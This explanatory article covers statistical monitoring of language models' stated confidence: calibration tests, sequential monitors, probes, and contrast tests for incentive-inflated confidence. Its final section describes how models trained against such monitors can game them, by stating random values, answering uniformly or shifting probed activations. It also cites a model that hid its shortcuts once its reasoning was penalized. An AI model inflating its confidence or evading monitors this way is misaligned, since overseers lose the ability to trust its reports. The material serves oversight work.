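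They applied this to twelve base models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error of the worst group exceeded the overall error by at least 6 points, and that group contained 41% of the test questions on average. Large groups are expected because the method sorts questions into only three (overconfident, underconfident and roughly calibrated), but the errors weren't confined to a few odd questions. Corrections based on the confidence value alone improved calibration overall but often worsened it where it had been good. These results are for output probabilities, and the groups might be different for stated confidence.

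A developer can start with simpler divisions, by task, difficulty and question format. Difficulty makes a large difference. In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), which computed confidence from entropy, average ECE rose from 0.110 on simple math word problems to 0.632 on the AIME 2025 competition. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in stated confidence. The developer should also keep the wording of the request and the confidence scale fixed in the baseline, since changing either can change the numbers even when the model stays the same.

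### Testing new answers

Suppose answers stated at 90% have been right 80% of the time, and now 70% of them are right. With baseline accuracy $a_0$, new accuracy $a$ and $n$ new answers, the gap in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{a - a_0}{\sqrt{a_0(1-a_0)/n}}$$

With 50 new answers, the gap is 1.8 standard errors, and chance produces a gap at least that large about one time in thirteen. With 200 answers, the gap is 3.5 standard errors, which chance produces less than one time in 2,000. These figures assume the 80% baseline is exact. If that baseline comes from only 200 earlier answers, its uncertainty reduces the 3.5 to about 2.3.

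A different mix of questions can produce the same drop. Suppose the old 90% answers were half easy questions, with 95% right, and half hard ones, with 65% right. If hard questions now make up five sixths of the total, accuracy falls to 70% although the model reports exactly as it did before. The fair comparison is with the accuracy that the baseline implies for the new mix:

$$a_{\text{expected}} = \sum_k w_k\, a_k$$

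where $w_k$ is the share of new answers from group $k$ and $a_k$ is that group's baseline accuracy. Here $a_{\text{expected}}$ is also 70%, so there is nothing to investigate.

AUROC depends on the mix too, because a set of very easy and very hard questions is easier to rank than a set of middling ones. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), which concerns models that predict credit risk, monitors the calibration slope. This is $\beta$ in

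$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $a$ the accuracy at that level. A change in $\alpha$ alone moves the whole curve up or down, while a lower $\beta$ means a flatter curve. The formula fails at stated values of 0% and 100%, so a developer has to replace these with something like 1% and 99%. For models that mostly state 100%, the slope will depend heavily on that choice.

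### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and each further check raises the overall risk. Medical researchers ran into this problem when they looked at trial results before all the patients had been treated. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* tabulated the risk in 1978, and *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* gives matching figures. The middle column below comes from these two sources. The last column shows the risk when each check uses only new answers.

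| Number of checks | False alarm, accumulating data | False alarm, new data each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | nearly 100% |

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) warns that someone who checks calibration every day for a year will almost certainly get a false alarm. This is true if each day's check uses only that day's answers. If each check uses all the answers so far, the risk is between 37% and 53%.

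A developer can check for a fall in accuracy after every answer, indefinitely, while keeping the total risk of a false alarm to at most 5%. The method is to track an imaginary bet that accuracy has fallen from 80% to 70%, starting with a stake of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. If accuracy is still 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, the stake in a fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the developer raises an alarm when it does. If accuracy has fallen to 70%, the stake grows by almost 3% per answer and typically reaches 20 after about 106 answers.

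This bet works well only against the drop it was designed for. If accuracy has fallen only to 78%, the stake tends to shrink and the alarm will probably never come. A confidence sequence covers all the possibilities. It is a series of intervals $CI_t$, one after each answer, such that

$$P(\theta_t \in CI_t \text{ for every } t \ge 1) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\theta_t$ is the true value at time $t$. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the truth at one time chosen in advance, while a 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing it at all times together.

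Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a formula simple enough for a spreadsheet. Scaled to answers that are either right or wrong, it is

$$\text{accuracy so far} \;\pm\; 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\log\log(2t) + 0.72\log(10.4/\alpha)}{t}}$$

After 200 answers with 70% right, the 95% interval runs from 56% to 84%, which still includes the earlier accuracy of 80%. If accuracy stays at 70%, the interval excludes 80% after about 420 answers. A single planned test would reach significance after about 60 answers. Howard and colleagues have tighter intervals that are at most twice as wide as ordinary ones, but an interval twice as wide still needs four times as many answers for the same precision.

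### The algorithm in *Alignment Monitoring*

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that uses confidence sequences and updates after every outcome. "Alignment" here means how well a predictive model fits its environment, not the model's goals or honesty. The paper's examples are probabilistic models of systems such as communication protocols, but the algorithm works for any series of predictions.

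It needs a scoring rule with values between $a$ and $b$, such as the Brier score, and a permitted error probability $\delta$. It starts with a count $t = 0$, an average score $\hat{E} = 0$ and a measure of variation $N = 1$. After each prediction and outcome, it does the following:

1. Compute the score $s$ of the prediction and add 1 to $t$.
2. Add $(s - \hat{E})^2$ to $N$, using the average from before this outcome.
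3. Update the average to $\hat{E} = \frac{(t-1)\hat{E} + s}{t}$.
4. Compute $g = 2\log\left(\frac{\pi \log N}{\sqrt{6}}\right) + \log\frac{2}{\delta}$ and output the interval $\hat{E} \pm \varepsilon$, where

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{2.13\,N g + 1.76\,(b-a)^2 g^2} + 1.33\,(b-a)\,g}{t}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of these intervals contains the predictions' average expected score up to that point, under the true probabilities. The first few intervals are unusable because the formula doesn't work when $N$ is close to 1 and $\log N$ is close to zero. The program stores only three numbers, however long it runs.

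To use the monitor on stated confidence, a developer can give it the baseline's prediction that each answer stated at 90% has an 80% chance of being right. If the baseline still holds, the average Brier score should be 0.16. If accuracy has fallen to 70%, the average should be 0.22, and with $\delta$ at 5%, the interval excludes 0.16 after about 620 answers. But the average covers the whole history, so earlier results can hide a recent drop. If accuracy falls after 2,000 answers that matched the baseline, detecting the drop takes about 1,100 more. Restarting the monitor every month avoids this, provided the developer divides $\delta$ among the restarts.

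A second version compares two predictors on the same outcomes, using methods from *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021). It computes an interval for the difference between their average scores and reaches a decision once the interval excludes zero. One useful baseline for a model's stated confidence is a constant prediction equal to the model's overall accuracy. If the constant scores better, users would do better to ignore the stated confidence until someone recalibrates it. In tests on simulated systems, Henzinger and colleagues needed 29 to 78 observations on average to reject a badly distorted predictor. Mildly distorted predictors usually took between 60 and 560 observations, and four comparisons were still undecided after 1,000.

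The method doesn't require independent outcomes, which matters because one user may ask ten related questions in a row. For the same reason, *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) uses a sequential monitor for a robot whose successive estimates share most of their information. Ordinary tests would treat those estimates as separate evidence.

Farran's monitor needs no baseline. It finds each outcome's position within the predicted distribution and ranks that position among the earlier ones. As long as calibration is stable, even if it is bad, every rank is equally likely. After a change, the ranks bunch together, and a bet against evenly spread ranks starts to gain. Because the time of a change is unknown, the monitor divides its stake among bets that start at every possible time. On synthetic data, it gave a false alarm in 3.8% of runs and caught the change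 in all the others. The average delay was 77 observations for a sudden change and 1,919 for one that spread in stages. ADWIN, an older detector, was faster in every case and had fewer false alarms in that test, but it has no guarantee over an unlimited run. Farran's monitor also can't tell an improvement from a decline, and it reacts more slowly after a long stable period.

Any such monitor can raise an alarm for a harmless reason. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out that some monitors test for any change in the stream of scores, including changes that cause no extra errors, while others are valid only for one fixed model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in a deployed system, users adapt to earlier answers, retrieval sources change and developers update the model. A new model version needs its own baseline.

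### Checks without correct answers

All of these tests need graded answers. A developer can run three other checks on every answer without grading. The first is the spread of the stated values. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) asked eight models twelve factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated 100% confidence on eleven of them and 95% on the other, a standard deviation of 1.4 points, compared with 15.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The marking program accepted eight of Flash's answers and wrongly rejected at least one more over a middle initial. A rule that sent answers below 80% confidence to a human reviewer would have caught none of Flash's errors.

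On a different set of 24 questions, Flash's confidence tracked its accuracy as well as any model's, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Confidence on those questions was rated from 1 to 10, which may account for some of the contrast. Developers should measure spread in the format users will see. A narrow spread is legitimate when all the questions are equally easy, so developers should again compare it with the baseline. Zhang and colleagues advise against using stated confidence for fine distinctions when it clusters near the top of its scale.

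The next check compares stated confidence with how often repeated samples agree with the answer. If the stated confidence is 95% but only four of ten new samples agree, the answer is worth checking. The two numbers needn't match in general, because a model can give the same answer consistently and still be right to state low confidence in it, but the typical gap between them should stay stable.

The gap between stated confidence and agreement among samples depends on the sampling temperature. When Sarfati and colleagues raised the temperature of their forecasting model from 0.2 to about 1.6, agreement among its samples fell from 66% to 30%, while its accuracy stayed near 37% and its stated confidence near 50%. Changing the temperature between two checks would therefore cause a large change in the gap that had nothing to do with how the model reports its confidence.

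The third comparison is with a probe, which requires access to the model's activations. Because the probe is trained on graded answers, a widening gap between its estimate and the stated confidence can suggest how large an error is, as well as that there is one. Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether a probe follows changes in a forecast. They removed a news article from the prompt or inserted a misleading one, and the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the forecast but not the written reasoning, and the directions still matched 79% of the time. Probes can fail on unfamiliar questions, so when the probe and the stated confidence disagree, there is reason to grade some answers to find out which is wrong.

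### The contrast test

None of these checks can establish that an incentive is distorting a report. To test for that, the developer has to keep the question the same and vary the audience, the stakes or the reward. The developer can also keep the answer the same by showing the model its earlier answer and asking only for a confidence rating. One prompt might tell the model that a customer will accept or reject the answer based on the rating, and another that nobody will use the rating.

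The test also needs a control with different wording and no incentive. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that rewording a request for confidence in the same answer, without changing the request's meaning, changed the scores enough to reverse decisions based on a threshold. The effect of the incentive is therefore the change in stated confidence beyond what rewording alone causes. The developer should also measure the internal signal under each prompt to see whether the model has reassessed its answer.

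*Nudgeability* (2026) shows how much such a paired design can detect. It inserted a sentence of either confidence or doubt at the same point in a model's reasoning and recorded whether the model then solved the problem itself or handed it to a tool. Across 18 combinations of open model and task, the median difference in tool use rate between the two conditions was 20.6 percentage points. Whether a model handed over a problem had little relation to whether it would have got that problem wrong. Because the inserted sentences offered no reward, the difference is evidence of suggestibility, which the rewording control has to remove.

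Comparing two ratings of the same answer takes fewer questions than an unpaired test, and it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Suppose the difference between a model's two ratings has a standard deviation of 15 points across questions. With 100 questions, the standard error is 1.5 points, so an average inflation of 5 points would be 3.3 standard errors from zero. Unpaired comparisons with few cases are much less conclusive. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, only 40% to 50% of the 480 assessments they analysed contained a figure to compare, so the small difference they found between public and private reports could easily be due to chance.

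Average confidence alone can mislead, because an incentive can also improve confidence reports. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* found that offering models a fictional currency had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, but the size of their bets separated reliable answers from doubtful ones. The comparison should therefore include the spread of the ratings and how closely they follow the internal signal. Both will change substantially if a model inflates its confidence only in its weakest answers.

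| Check | Constant shift | Tilt | Saturation | Shared error | Incentive-dependent report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded answers against the baseline | Yes | Yes, with varied difficulty | Yes, as low AUROC | Yes, on graded topics | Only if graded in both settings |
| Spread of stated values | No | Weak sign | Yes | No | Only if compared across settings |
| Repeated samples | Sign of a new shift | Partly | Shows what the report leaves out | No | Only if compared across settings |
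| Probe | Yes, if the probe is calibrated | Yes, if the probe is calibrated | Shows what the report leaves out | Only on topics like its training questions | Only if compared across settings |
| Contrast test | No | No | No | No | Yes, for the incentives tested |

A comparison with the baseline reveals only new departures. A constant shift present from the start is part of the baseline, so the developer finds it by comparing the baseline with the diagonal.

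### Where the checks run out

Grading is slow and expensive. If a fifth of a model's answers carry a stated confidence of 90% and people grade 5% of all answers, the model must produce 20,000 answers to yield 200 graded ones at that level. For forecasts, the correct answer may not be known for months. Errors reported by users are a biased sample, because users are least likely to notice the confident ones. The graded answers therefore have to be a random sample within each group. Reweighting by group also fails for kinds of questions that the baseline never included.

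Strong models are also hard to check because they make so few errors. If a model states 99% confidence and gets 100 answers in a row right, its true error rate could still be close to 3%. Estimates of discrimination are even less precise. With 10 errors among 1,000 answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way. The developer can add harder questions to produce more errors, but the model's confidence on those may not be typical of ordinary use.

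Checks that don't use correct answers will miss some errors, because the samples, the probe and the report all agree on them. Sarfati and colleagues found that such errors can persist even when a model reasons. They made a larger forecasting model answer without reasoning, and when its answer was wrong, it had usually given the right one no noticeable probability. When allowed to reason before answering, the model corrected only 4% of these errors and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Detecting them requires something outside the model, such as a document, an experiment or a person who knows the subject. A second model is a weaker substitute, since models often fail on the same questions.

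### Training against a monitor

If a developer uses a monitor as a training reward, the model may improve its score without improving what the monitor was meant to measure. A reward for spread in stated confidence can teach the model to state random numbers. A reward for matching stated confidence to the agreement among repeated samples can teach it to give the same answer every time, which raises agreement to the level of its inflated confidence. If training can change the activations that a probe reads, it can also raise the probe's estimate on wrong answers.

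Rewarding the model on graded outcomes is safer, because under a Brier penalty it scores best on the training questions when its stated confidence matches its internal estimate. The remaining risk is that the model learns something that holds only for those questions.

There seems to be no published experiment that trains stated confidence against a probe and then checks whether the probe still predicts errors. After Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to state calibrated confidence, a newly fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.929 on competition mathematics, slightly higher than before. So training stated confidence did not destroy the internal signal. But that training didn't reward the model for changing the probe's output, and fitting a new probe can't show whether an old one would have kept working. The closest warning comes from Google, which accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning,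 after which the model mentioned its shortcuts less often.

Oliveira leaves the spread check's thresholds out of the main text so that developers don't train models to meet them. This is a mild deterrent at best, because the thresholds are in the released scoring code. Keeping some checks out of training is a stronger precaution. A developer could train on graded outcomes and use the probe and the contrast test only for evaluation, with incentives in the contrast test that never appeared in training. After each round of training, the developer could also compare the old probe with a newly fitted one on the same graded answers. If the new probe works and the old one no longer does, the information is still in the model but has moved, and any monitor built on the old probe needs replacing.
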